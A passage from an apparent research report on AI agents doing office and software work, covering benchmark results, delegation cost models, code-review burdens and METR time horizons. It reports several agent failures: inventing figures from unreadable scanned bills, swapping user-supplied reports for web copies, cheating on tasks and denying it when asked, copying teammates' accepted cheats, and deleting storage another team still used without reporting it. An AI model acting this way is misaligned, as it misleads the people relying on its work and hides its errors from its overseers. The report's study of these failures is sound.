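| Computation | 71.5 | 49.3 | 67.4 |
| Writing | 94.4 | 64.6 | 91.7 |
| Design | 91.7 | 60.6 | 65.0 |
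| All tasks | 84.6 | 47.3 | 53.0 |

Wang and colleagues report in their main text that agents' success rates were 32.5 to 49.5 per cent lower than people's. Their appendix gives the same range for a different comparison, between how much of a task agents completed and how much they got right. The gap calculated from the success rates is 31.6 to 50.1 percentage points, depending on the agent, so the conclusion is about the same.

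The engineering result is surprising because developers have put so much effort into coding agents. The researchers explain that these tasks also required agents to set up software and start servers, and that ChatGPT Agent had trouble accessing the sandbox's websites, probably because of security restrictions. Some of the gap may therefore come from the agents' limited access. The best agent came close to people in writing, but there were only two writing tasks, and both called for documents with a standard structure.

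In data analysis, the most serious problem was wrong calculations, which occurred in 37.5 per cent of cases. They often came from a false assumption about the instructions, such as that the entries should be grouped by date. A manager could easily miss such a mistake because the arithmetic itself may be correct.

On the tasks that both people and agents completed, agents took 88.3 per cent less time and 96.4 per cent fewer actions. The second figure is less informative, because an agent can write an entire file in one action. Limiting the comparison to completed tasks means that agents don't look faster just for giving up early, but it also favours the tasks that suited agents best.

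The freelance professionals charged $24.79 per task on average. OpenHands cost $0.94 with GPT-4o (96.2 per cent less) and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4 (90.4 per cent less). These figures don't include the cost of checking the agent's work. If checking a result took a person a third as long as producing it, the check would cost about $8 at their rates, more than three times the cost of the more expensive agent. Using the agent would still be cheaper if its work was right, but most of the cost would be for human time.

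### Invented receipts and substituted files

Some of the agents' failures would have been hard to notice. One task required workers to copy figures from scanned bills into a spreadsheet, which is tedious but easy for a person. An agent that couldn't read the bills made up plausible figures and put them in an Excel file, without mentioning this in its written reasoning.

In another task, the user supplied companies' annual reports. The agent had trouble extracting numbers from them, so it searched the web for annual reports and used those instead. This may have done little harm because the reports were public. But if an analyst gave an agent a store's private sales file, anything it found online would be a different document.

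Both agents kept going when they should have stopped and reported a problem. The researchers measured how far each agent got through its tasks by finding its last step that matched something a person had done. Manus got through 86.4 per cent of the work by this measure, but its success rate was only 53.0 per cent. Wang and colleagues suggest that training may encourage agents to keep going if it rewards them for producing a result without checking its quality or how they got it.

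Fabrication also shows a weakness in the workflow method. When the agent invented the receipt data, the label for that step still described a program to extract data from the receipts. A person's workflow would contain a similar step, so the two could count as a match even though the agent had extracted nothing. The 83.0 per cent may therefore include some steps that agents only appeared to do. The researchers acknowledge that their labels often repeat the user's instructions even when an agent hasn't followed them. They don't report how often agents made up data.

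### How often agents cheat now

Newer tests measure how often agents engage in a broader kind of misconduct called reward hacking, which means getting credit for a task without properly doing it. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a reward-hacking benchmark that covers 20 models. It reports the share of runs in which each model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks.

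Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the seven models with the lowest cheating rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and its GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1 per cent. Among Google's models, the rate was 8.0 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon, 18.6 per cent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

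Faisal says cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent shouldn't cross. In one case, an agent was supposed to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

These rates show that how often agents cheat depends on the model. Two companies that delegate the same task to different models may see very different amounts of cheating, and the choice of model may matter more than any supervision. The test covers many kinds of cheating, so we can't use these rates to estimate how often a current agent would invent figures for an unreadable bill.

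Whether agents cheat also depends on their circumstances. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. The agents worked in teams and could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When Vaid told them that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated.

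Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34 per cent of the agents that saw the cheat still cheated. The behaviour also carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70 per cent of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had earlier seen an empty record. An agent's low rate of cheating when it works alone may therefore be a poor guide to how it behaves in a team.

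*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. The tests took place before the newest models came out, but they suggest that asking an agent whether it did the work honestly is not enough without also checking the work.

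People also cut corners, and none of these tests had people do the same tasks, so the results can't show that agents cheat more than people do.

### What models still misread

The agent that invented receipt data did so because it couldn't read the bills. Models have since become much better at reading images, but they still make mistakes that most people wouldn't. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. One question is how many of the coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them.

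The questions come in families of four, consisting of an original and three close variants. Each model answered every question six times. The five best models were right about 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try. The researchers also calculated a much stricter score, the probability that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each. For one question with *c* correct answers out of six, the chance that four answers drawn at random are all correct is:

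*c(c − 1)(c − 2)(c − 3) / (6 × 5 × 4 × 3)*

The family's score is the product of this figure for its four questions. Suppose a model gets three of them right every time and gets the fourth wrong once. Its accuracy is 23 out of 24, or 96 per cent. But with *c* equal to 5, the formula gives one third for the fourth question, so the family's score is only 33 per cent. The five best models averaged 85.8 per cent on this measure, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4 per cent.

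This strict score better measures what matters when nobody checks the work. An analyst who delegates a stack of receipts needs every figure to be right, because one error can make the total wrong.

About 73 per cent of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception. The models misjudged a position, direction or path in 31 per cent of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects in 23 per cent. Many errors were small, such as a count that was off by one, which makes them harder to notice than absurd ones.

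More reasoning didn't help much with images. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its strict score fell from 97.5 to 55.1 per cent on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 69.9 to 66.8 per cent on vision questions. A user who pays for more reasoning may therefore get much better calculations from figures the model still misreads.

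People also made mistakes on these questions, with a single person answering 90.8 per cent of the originals in the final set correctly. In a larger set of candidate questions, people scored highest on vision, at 84 per cent, and lowest on mathematical and rule-following questions, at 76 per cent. The models, by contrast, scored highest on the mathematical questions, at 98 per cent, with 83 per cent on vision. The models' figures come from the final set, so only the order of the categories is comparable. Reading text in images was among the easiest skills for people and among the hardest for models, which fits the trouble that agents had with scanned bills a year earlier.

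The test probably overstates how often models fail in everyday use, since the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. The test also gave models no tools. An agent with tools might enlarge part of a receipt, or add up the items and notice that the sum doesn't match the printed total, but the test doesn't show whether it would do so reliably.

### Gaps that people leave on purpose

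In all these tests, someone else decided what the agent should work on. People at work often have to decide this for themselves, and agents behave differently here too. In *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization*, Gyevnár and DeDeo (2026) studied this choice using nine mathematics projects in which people had written proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

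A Lean project consists of many connected definitions and smaller results that build up to a final theorem. People can write the word "sorry" in place of a proof, and Lean then accepts the rest of the file, so they can prove that result later.

The projects kept a history of every set of changes their members saved, more than 6,000 in all. Gyevnár and DeDeo went back to the state of the project before each set of changes, told an agent to take the next step, and compared its edits with what people had done. They tested agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2.

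Agents worked on gaps more than people did. Between 59 and 92 per cent of the existing definitions they modified contained a "sorry", which marks a gap, depending on the agent, compared with 19 per cent for people. People spent more of their time in the densely connected middle of a proof, where its main ideas tend to be, while agents worked more at the edges, near the basic definitions or the final theorem.

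People also made smaller edits than the agents. When they modified a definition, they typically changed 20 characters, compared with 84 to 150 for the agents. People often changed several connected definitions together, while roughly three quarters of the agents' edits had no connection to anything else they changed at the same time. The agents mostly left existing work unchanged and added to it. None deleted more than 618 definitions over the course of the projects, while people deleted 4,913.

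People may have good reasons for leaving a gap that an agent could fill. If the missing proof is routine and slow to write, an agent's help is welcome. But the proof might also depend on a result that nobody has formalised yet, or on a decision about the structure of the whole argument. Sometimes the authors already know that the statement is false as written and will have to change. Between 25 and 48 per cent of the statements with gaps that agents chose to work on later changed, depending on the agent. In those cases, a proof of the old version might have been useless.

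The same thing could happen with the analyst's sales report. Suppose the analyst leaves a column for returned goods blank because head office hasn't decided how to count them. An agent that opens the spreadsheet and looks for something to do may fill in the column. Its figures could be correct under one rule and still be unhelpful, because filling in the column removes the analyst's sign that a decision is missing.

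The instruction in the experiment was very vague, and Gyevnár and DeDeo accept that filling the marked gaps was a reasonable way to interpret it. A new human contributor might do the same. The human figures are also averages over many contributors, some of whom probably do little except fill gaps. A more specific instruction might remove much of the difference, but somebody who knew the project would have to write it, after working out which gaps were ready to fill.

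## Does it help more to hand over one step or the whole task?

People who handed single steps to AI finished 24.3 per cent faster than people who used no AI, while people who handed over the whole task were 17.7 per cent slower. These figures come from Wang and colleagues' recordings for *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, in which hired professionals could use any tools they liked. If the percentages are changes in working time, an hour's work would take about 45 minutes with help on one step and 71 minutes with the whole task handed over.

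The two groups also worked differently. Pairs of people who used no AI had 84.0 per cent of their steps in common. People who used AI for a single step matched the unaided workers almost as well, at 76.8 per cent, because they had mostly swapped one tool for another, for example by asking ChatGPT for logo ideas instead of browsing design templates. For people who handed over the whole task, the match fell to 40.3 per cent. They had moved from building things to reviewing them, which meant looking through files, writing to the AI, and reading and debugging its programs. Wang and colleagues attribute the slowdown partly to this extra work, which often took longer than doing the task by hand.

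### About three workflows

The evidence for the slowdown comes from very few people. People used AI tools in 24.5 per cent of the 48 human workflows, or about 12, and in three quarters of those they used AI only for particular steps. That leaves about three in which somebody handed over the whole task, so one person's trouble with a faulty program could account for much of the result.

The workers also chose how to use AI. Wang and colleagues say those with less expertise in the task were more likely to hand over all of it. These workers might have been slow anyway, and would probably take longer to find the mistakes in an AI's program. The 24.3 per cent figure, which rests on about nine workflows, may be biased the other way, since someone who can pick the right step to delegate probably knows the task well.

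A much larger study of programmers, Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, found a similar pattern. Less experienced programmers used AI for 37 per cent of their code and experienced ones for 27 per cent, yet only the experienced ones became more productive. Comparing heavy users with light users while ignoring experience would underestimate how much AI helps skilled people.

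### A break-even rule

Some simple arithmetic is more useful here than an average over three workflows. Suppose a task takes *H* minutes by hand. Delegating it takes *S* minutes to specify the work and *C* minutes to check the result. The agent gets it right with probability *p*, and if it fails, the person does the task by hand after all. The expected time with the agent is:

*S + C + (1 − p) × H*

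This is less than *H* when:

*S + C < p × H*

Delegation saves time when specifying the task and checking the result together take less time than the agent's chance of success multiplied by the time to do the task oneself.

Suppose the analyst's sales report takes 60 minutes by hand. With an agent, the analyst takes 5 minutes to specify the task and 15 to check the result, and still has to write the report by hand if the agent fails. If the agent succeeds with probability 0.6, the average report takes 44 minutes, a saving of 16. If the probability is only 0.3, the average is 62 minutes, and the analyst would do better without the agent. The break-even probability is one in three, because specifying and checking take a third as long as writing the report by hand.

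*GDPval* (2025), which tests AI models on professional tasks, uses nearly the same calculation, called "try 1 time, then fix it", but adds the time the model takes to produce its work. The rule above leaves out that time because the analyst can do something else while the model works, but someone who waits should include it.

AI models speed up work much less when human time is counted. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, points out that when OpenAI announced GDPval, it said leading models could do the benchmark's tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. When the time an expert spends reviewing the output and redoing whatever failed is included, the speedup for GPT-5 is between 1.12 and 1.39 times.

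Even with a perfect agent, a person would still have to specify the task and check the result, so the speedup can't exceed *H / (S + C)*. That limit is a threefold speedup for the sales report. Lijo calculates that review time alone limits GPT-5 to a 3.6-fold speedup on GDPval's tasks. A more accurate agent doesn't raise this limit unless people can spend less time checking its work.

### The time saved by not checking

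The rule assumes that checking finds every mistake. Lijo imagines two analysts who each use a model to write a one-page brief with figures from three companies' filings, a task that takes 90 minutes by hand. The first compares the draft with the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The second reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six. The second analyst is faster, but the two wrong figures are still in the brief, and correcting them later will take somebody time.

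How much checking is enough depends on what a missed error costs. In Lijo's model, a draft contains an error with probability *q*, and *V* minutes of checking will find it, if it is there, with probability 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find an error. An error costs *R* minutes to repair if the checker finds it and *c* minutes if it gets through. The expected cost of checking and errors together is:

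*V + q × (1 − e^(−V/κ)) × R + q × e^(−V/κ) × c*

The best stopping point is where one more minute of checking would save exactly one minute of expected trouble. Setting the derivative to zero gives:

*V = κ × ln(q / q₀), where q₀ = κ / (c − R)*

Lijo's example has κ = 5, *R* = 10 and *c* = 600, for an error that would take ten hours to fix, so *q₀* is about 0.85 per cent. If 10 per cent of the agent's drafts are wrong, a draft is worth checking for about 12 minutes. At 1 per cent it is worth checking for less than a minute, and below 0.85 per cent it is not worth checking at all.

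As long as checking is worthwhile, a sensible person checks until the chance of a remaining error falls to *q₀*, however good the agent is. At first, therefore, better agents make the work faster but not more accurate.

Trusting the agent too much also makes the work look faster. In this example, someone who believes that an agent errs a tenth as often as it does would appear to save about 12 minutes per task, but would lose 33.5 minutes overall once the effects of missed errors are counted. Lijo tested this with an AI model as the reviewer. When given an error rate ten times too low, the model checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of briefs instead of none. There is also some evidence from people. In an experiment Lijo cites, consultants used AI on a task chosen to be just beyond what it did well. They finished faster than consultants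 without AI but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right.

The 17.7 per cent slowdown among workers who handed over a whole task may partly reflect the time they spent carefully debugging the result. We can't tell which group used AI better without knowing how many errors remained in each group's work.

### Five steps at once

Suppose an agent has a 0.9 chance of getting each of the sales report's five steps right, and each step's outcome is independent of the others. Its chance of getting the whole report right is then 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so it would fail on about two reports in five.

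Handing over one step at a time lets the analyst catch an error before it spreads, but the extra requests and checks take time. Suppose a report has five steps, each of which takes 12 minutes by hand, and a single step takes 2 minutes to specify and 4 to check. Handing over the steps separately takes 30 minutes of specifying and checking, compared with 20 for the whole report at once, but each failure requires 12 minutes of rework instead of 60. The table shows the expected time for the report, in minutes.

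| How the analyst works | Every step succeeds at 0.9 | One step at 0.3, the others at 0.9 | Every step succeeds at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 60.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Whole report in one request | 44.6 | 68.2 | 22.9 |
| One step at a time, with any 0.3 step done by hand | 36.0 | 40.8 | 30.6 |

A single weak step is enough to make handing over the whole task slower than using no agent. But when every step is very reliable, handing over the whole task is faster than checking between steps, because the checks take more time than they save. Keeping most of the work doesn't help in itself. An analyst who delegated only the cleaning, at a reliability of 0.9, and did the other four steps by hand would still need about 55 minutes.

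These numbers are invented and based on the assumption that a task either fully succeeds or fully fails. In practice, an analyst who finds a wrong total can often correct that step and keep the rest, so handing over the whole task is less risky than it looks in the table.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* argues for longer handovers. In one example, a data scientist defines a question, fetches the data, builds the analysis, drafts a report and presents it. If AI drafts the report, a person has to check the draft. If AI also does the analysis, the person still checks only the draft, so the longer handover adds no checking, and its only drawback is a lower chance of success. It may therefore make sense to give AI a step that a person would do better, because if the person did that step, they would have to stop and check the AI's work before and after it.

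The paper finds that people do seem to use AI in this way. They are more likely to give AI a particular kind of step when they also give it the steps on either side. This is evidence about where people use AI, but it doesn't show that using it this way saves them time.

The most doubtful assumption is that a draft takes the same effort to check no matter how much of the underlying work AI did. Suppose the agent counts returned goods as sales while cleaning the data. The finished slides will look normal, and an analyst who didn't clean the data may have to go back to the store files to find the mistake. For work like this, checking only at the end is either slow or unreliable.

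### Leaving the weak step to a person

Wang and colleagues tried having a person do the step that an agent struggled with. The agent, Manus, had failed a data analysis task because it got stuck finding the files. On a second attempt, a person gathered the files from the folders, and Manus produced a correct spreadsheet. It completed the analysis 68.7 per cent faster than a person working alone.

This resembles the middle column of the table, where one bad step spoils a task the agent could otherwise do. But it was one trial on one task, and the researchers already knew where the agent would get stuck. Someone with a new task doesn't know this, and may find out only after a failed attempt.

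To help people predict which steps to delegate, Wang and colleagues sort work by how easily a program can do it:

- **Readily programmable** work has a reliable solution in code. Cleaning a spreadsheet is an example, and with 10,000 rows a program is both faster and less error-prone than a person editing by hand. They recommend giving this work to agents.
- **Half programmable** work can be done in code, but not by the route a person would take, as when agents wrote HTML instead of using Figma. Wang and colleagues leave open whether agents should get better at such detours or learn to use people's tools.
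- **Less programmable** work depends on seeing, and has no dependable solution in code. One of the hired professionals tried to copy the figures from the scanned bills with a program, got poor results and gave up. Wang and colleagues find it easier for a person to read such bills and type in the numbers.

As a delegation rule, this mainly helps estimate *p*, the chance of success, and helps less with checking. An agent can clean 10,000 rows with a program that runs without errors but relies on a wrong assumption, and the size of the file makes the mistake harder to spot. The boundaries also move as models get better at tasks such as reading bills.

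### Students with a copilot and an agent

The most direct comparison of handing over less or more of a task comes from programming, where handing over more helped more. Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Code with Me or for Me?*, asked 20 students to solve programming problems with two tools, GitHub Copilot and the agent OpenHands. Copilot suggested code and answered questions while the student ran the programs. OpenHands could edit files, run code and correct its own errors. Each student used both tools in random order, for 40 minutes per tool.

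Students solved 25 per cent of the problems correctly with the copilot and 60 per cent with the agent. Correct solutions took 25.1 minutes of the student's time with the copilot and 12.5 minutes with the agent. Much of the difference came from chores such as installing the right software, which students using the copilot had to do before they could run anything. One student spent about eight minutes on this, while the agent did it without being asked.

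If we include the time the agent spent working, however, its solutions took 27.9 minutes, about as long as the copilot's. The agent saves people time only if they have something else to do while it works, and one student complained of "just kind of sitting there". The times also cover only successful attempts, about five with the copilot and 12 with the agent.

This contradicts Wang and colleagues less directly than it seems to. Nobody in Chen's study worked without AI, so both tools might have been slower than programming by hand, or both faster. The students handed more of the steps to the agent, but they still had to guide it and test its work, because the researchers had picked problems that existing agents failed to solve alone.

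That made the work harder to understand. In a survey afterwards, 55 per cent of students said they understood the copilot's output better than the agent's, although the overall preference was not statistically significant. One student asked the agent whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file and, if so, why. Most students said they wouldn't switch to the agent, despite its better results.

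### Experienced developers

Expertise doesn't guarantee a gain either. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, ran a randomised trial between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced developers working on their own open-source projects. The developers listed 246 tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent), although the developers had expected to be faster.

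The participants could use the AI however they liked, so we can't tell from the trial whether they lost time on single steps or on larger handovers. It does show that people who know their work thoroughly and remain responsible for it can be slower with AI. Lijo re-analysed the data and found a slowdown of 19 or 24 per cent, depending on how the average is calculated. Nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so based on these data, AI could have helped on anywhere from 3 to 82 per cent of the tasks.

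METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers. METR (2026) reports that AI reduced working time by 18 per cent for the ten developers who returned from the first trial, and by 4 per cent for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because the developers who expected most from AI were the least willing to work without it. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of those surveyed said they left out tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

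Some developers also found it hard to record their time, since they worked on something else while an agent ran. As with the waiting students, elapsed time doesn't show how much effort a person put in. If a developer supervises three agents at once, the time from start to finish of any one task is a poor measure of the developer's work on it.

Asking people how much faster AI makes them is easier but less reliable. In a survey of technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while estimates of how much the value of their work increased ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

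### More code, more to review

Larger studies of software companies and projects track what happens after the agent finishes. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer had asked them to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the average number of pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review) had risen from 21.2 a month to 44.3, and about 90 per cent of them were labelled as written by AI.

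AI accounted for only part of this. When He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier output and allowed for company-wide changes, their main estimate of the gain was 1.46 times. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI and grew further with use. Developers weren't assigned to use AI at random, and some stricter methods gave smaller and less certain estimates of the effect of adoption. The gain was concentrated in newer code. In repositories (collections of code) dating from before 2022, the gain was about 12 per cent and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

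Reviewers bore much of the burden, each handling about twice as many pull requests. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39 to 21 per cent, while automated reviews rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. In the break-even rule, the company kept *C* down partly by having people check less. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is reassuring, but this crude measure misses code that works but is hard to maintain.

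Other developers report the same pressure. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey with 239 valid responses, 77.8 per cent of respondents said they had more pull requests to review after AI-written ones became common in their projects.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers to compare agents that a developer supervises in real time with agents that work alone and return a finished change. Supervised agents raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by 109 per cent. Autonomous agents added commits of their own equal to another 34 per cent of the developer's earlier output. Developers who adopted autonomous agents generally used supervised ones too, so the larger figure doesn't show that supervised agents help more. For pull requests, autonomous agents added 72 per cent and supervised ones 65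 per cent.

Both kinds of gain were smaller for measures closer to a finished product. Agents and the older autocomplete tools together raised commits by 180 per cent, but the number of projects developers worked on by only 50 per cent and software releases by 30 per cent. In four app stores, the researchers found more new apps overall but no increase in how much people used them.

Their explanation is that somebody still has to review, combine and release the code. They model each stage as mixing the output of the stage before with new effort, and estimate that the two are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution σ of 0.25. If the effort at the next stage stays fixed, then even an unlimited supply of code can multiply that stage's output by no more than:

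*(1 − θ)^(σ / (σ − 1))*

Here θ is the percentage by which the stage's output rises when it receives 1 per cent more code. If θ is 0.5, say, the limit is 1.26, so infinitely productive programmers would raise the next stage's output by 26 per cent.

The developers in this study chose their own tools, and people tend to adopt tools when they are busy. To see how much this might matter, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to Docker, a programming tool without AI, and found a 23 per cent rise in commits. That rise is too small to explain the effect of supervised agents, but it is a reason to treat the exact figures with caution.

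### Single steps with 2026 agents

None of these studies randomly assigned people to hand either one step or a whole task to a 2026 agent, so nobody has properly repeated Wang and colleagues' comparison. The available evidence suggests that handing over a single step no longer has a general advantage, if it ever did. As early as 2025, Chen and colleagues found better results when people handed over more of the task. By April 2026, the developers He and colleagues studied were routinely submitting changes labelled as AI-written and producing more.

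As models improve, handing over more of a task at once should become more worthwhile, because checking between steps helps less when each step is more reliable. Demirer and colleagues found that the gains of early adopters of the agent Claude Code rose sharply after Anthropic released its model Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and they credit the model more than the users' experience. A study by He and colleagues found no extra gain for AI users after the same release, but the estimate is imprecise because few developers at the company they studied were still working without AI by then.

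Handing over a single step is still better when the agent is weak at one part of a task, when an early mistake is hard to see in the finished work, or when the person couldn't judge the whole result. It also makes it easier to learn how far to trust an agent. Lijo calculates that to be 95 per cent confident that an agent's error rate is below 0.85 per cent, someone would have to check 352 pieces of its work and find no errors. An analyst who delegates a quarterly report would need 88 years to check that many. If the analyst instead delegates the cleaning of 50 store files each quarter and checks each one, it would take less than two years, provided that the model stays the same.

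## How large a task can an agent finish alone?

On software tasks with checkable answers, the best public AI models now have an even chance of finishing work that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. The tasks that agents can finish reliably are much smaller, and nobody has measured that limit well for most kinds of office work. Researchers have measured the size of a task mainly by counting its steps and by timing people who do it.

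### Counting steps

In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang and colleagues measure a task's complexity by counting its steps. They divide the record of an agent's run into a hierarchy of workflow steps, using the method from the earlier study of office workers, and count the steps each task contains at the finest level. For example, building the slides for the sales report has a complexity of 3 if it consists of choosing a layout, pasting in the charts and writing the titles. Larger steps also count as tasks, so one run supplies tasks of several sizes.

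The success rate at complexity *k* is the share of tasks of that complexity that the agent completes:

*SR(k) = tasks of complexity k completed / all tasks of complexity k*

The user then chooses a threshold *H*, the lowest success rate they will accept. The agent's autonomy is the highest complexity at which it meets the threshold:

*Autonomy = max {k : SR(k) ≥ H}*

Suppose an agent has these success rates on the analyst's kind of work. The numbers are invented.

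| Complexity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate (per cent) | 96 | 93 | 90 | 84 | 78 | 66 | 55 | 41 |

The agent's autonomy level is 4 at a threshold of 80 per cent and 7 at a threshold of 50 per cent, so an autonomy level means little without its threshold.

If the whole sales report has a complexity of 8, the agent will get it right only 41 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues recommend splitting a task above the agent's level into simpler subtasks. The analyst could divide the report into two halves of complexity 4, each of which the agent completes 84 per cent of the time.

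This advice works only if somebody checks the halves. If they succeed or fail independently, the agent gets both right 71 per cent of the time, which is much better than 41 per cent but still below the 80 per cent threshold. Smaller pieces don't solve the problem. The agent would get four pieces of complexity 2 all right 75 per cent of the time, and eight single steps 72 per cent. Even though each piece meets the threshold, the whole report doesn't unless the analyst catches failures along the way.

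### Success by complexity

Wang and colleagues applied the measure to the available records of agents' runs on 43 benchmarks. Success fell sharply as complexity rose, even in software engineering, where agents do best and where most of the tasks are. Agents showed more autonomy in design. They were good at self-contained thinking and producing output, but worse at finding information and coordinating with others. On the few coding benchmarks that allowed a fair comparison, the model and the surrounding software both mattered, mainly for tasks of medium complexity. All these runs predate the current generation of models.

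Outside computing, business and office work, the benchmarks contain few tasks with a complexity above 6, so they provide little evidence about whether agents can finish larger ones. An agent for legal work might manage a complexity of 12 without anyone having tested it. Some of the benchmarks that most resemble paid work also contributed few tasks. GDPval supplied 220, and the Remote Labor Index, which tests how far AI can automate remote work, supplied nine.

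Testers can't easily establish from a few tasks that an agent meets a high threshold. An agent with a true success rate of 55 per cent has about a one in 20 chance of completing five tasks out of five. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is at least 80 per cent, a tester would need 14 successes and no failures on tasks of that complexity.

### Problems with the step count

Wang and colleagues prefer to measure a task in steps rather than human working time because time also depends on the person's ability. But their count has a similar weakness, since the steps come from the agent's run. An agent that tries four ways of opening a file adds steps to the task. If it then fails, the result is recorded as a failure on a more complex task, and this alone could make success seem to fall as complexity rises. An agent that gives up on a hard task after two steps may appear to have failed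 an easy one. Counting the steps in one reference workflow per task, and using that count for every agent, would avoid both errors.

To test the count, the researchers had a language model compare task descriptions from neighbouring levels. It judged the higher-level task to be more complex in 82.6 per cent of comparisons, which is respectable for tasks that differ by a single step. But the count ignores how steps depend on one another, which the researchers say is difficult to estimate from a benchmark's descriptions. Cleaning eight unrelated files could therefore be rated as complex as doing eight calculations that each use the previous result.

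A language model also judges whether each step succeeded. A model that relies on the steps' labels could count the invented receipt data from the earlier study as a success. Such errors might explain part of the good result in design, because it is easier to confirm that a web page exists than that it looks right.

Taking the maximum causes a different problem. Suppose there were only three tasks at complexity 8 and the agent completed all of them. With a threshold of 80 per cent, its autonomy would jump from 4 to 8, even though it fell short at 5, 6 and 7. Real success rates don't always fall steadily as complexity rises. Wang and colleagues found that agents' problems with finding information and coordinating were worst on the simpler tasks. Their written definition requires "statistical confidence", which would rule out a result based on three lucky tasks, but their formula omits this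 requirement. A safer definition of autonomy would be the highest level for which the agent meets the threshold at that level and every level below it.

### METR's time horizon

METR, which ran the trials with experienced developers, measures a task by how long it takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete each task as fast as they can, and averages their successful times. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

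*ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂ t*

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success and *t* is the human time. A more capable agent has a higher *α*, while *β* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent time horizon is the human time at which *p* is one half. The left side is then zero, which gives:

*t₅₀ = 2^(α/β)*

This method fixes the size of a task before any agent attempts it, so an agent can't make the task larger by taking unnecessary steps. But it needs human timings, which are expensive. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid measurement for 29 per cent of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

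A time horizon measures the length of a task by how long it takes people, not by how long an agent can keep working. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Adding more of the same work doesn't make a task longer. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one.

METR's latest figures are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Public models have horizons of up to 27 hours, or more than three eight-hour working days, on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, which would multiply them by ten in a year. They doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

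METR needed harder tasks because the old ones had become nearly too easy to measure what models could do. It had enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228, but still warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Cotra, who works at METR, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. There were few very long tasks, and the times humans would need for them were more often guesses. METR (2026) also found that the results had become more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting one mistake cut the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent.

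The trend is more certain than any one model's horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous analyst allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But if those times were systematically wrong by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

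Nguyen and Fithian tested whether longer tasks are harder for AI. Across the 228 tasks, longer ones were generally harder, but among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, length barely predicts difficulty. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models passed this range some time ago. But there could be a similar range among longer tasks, in which case a rapid rise in the horizon would overstate progress.

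### From half the time to nearly always

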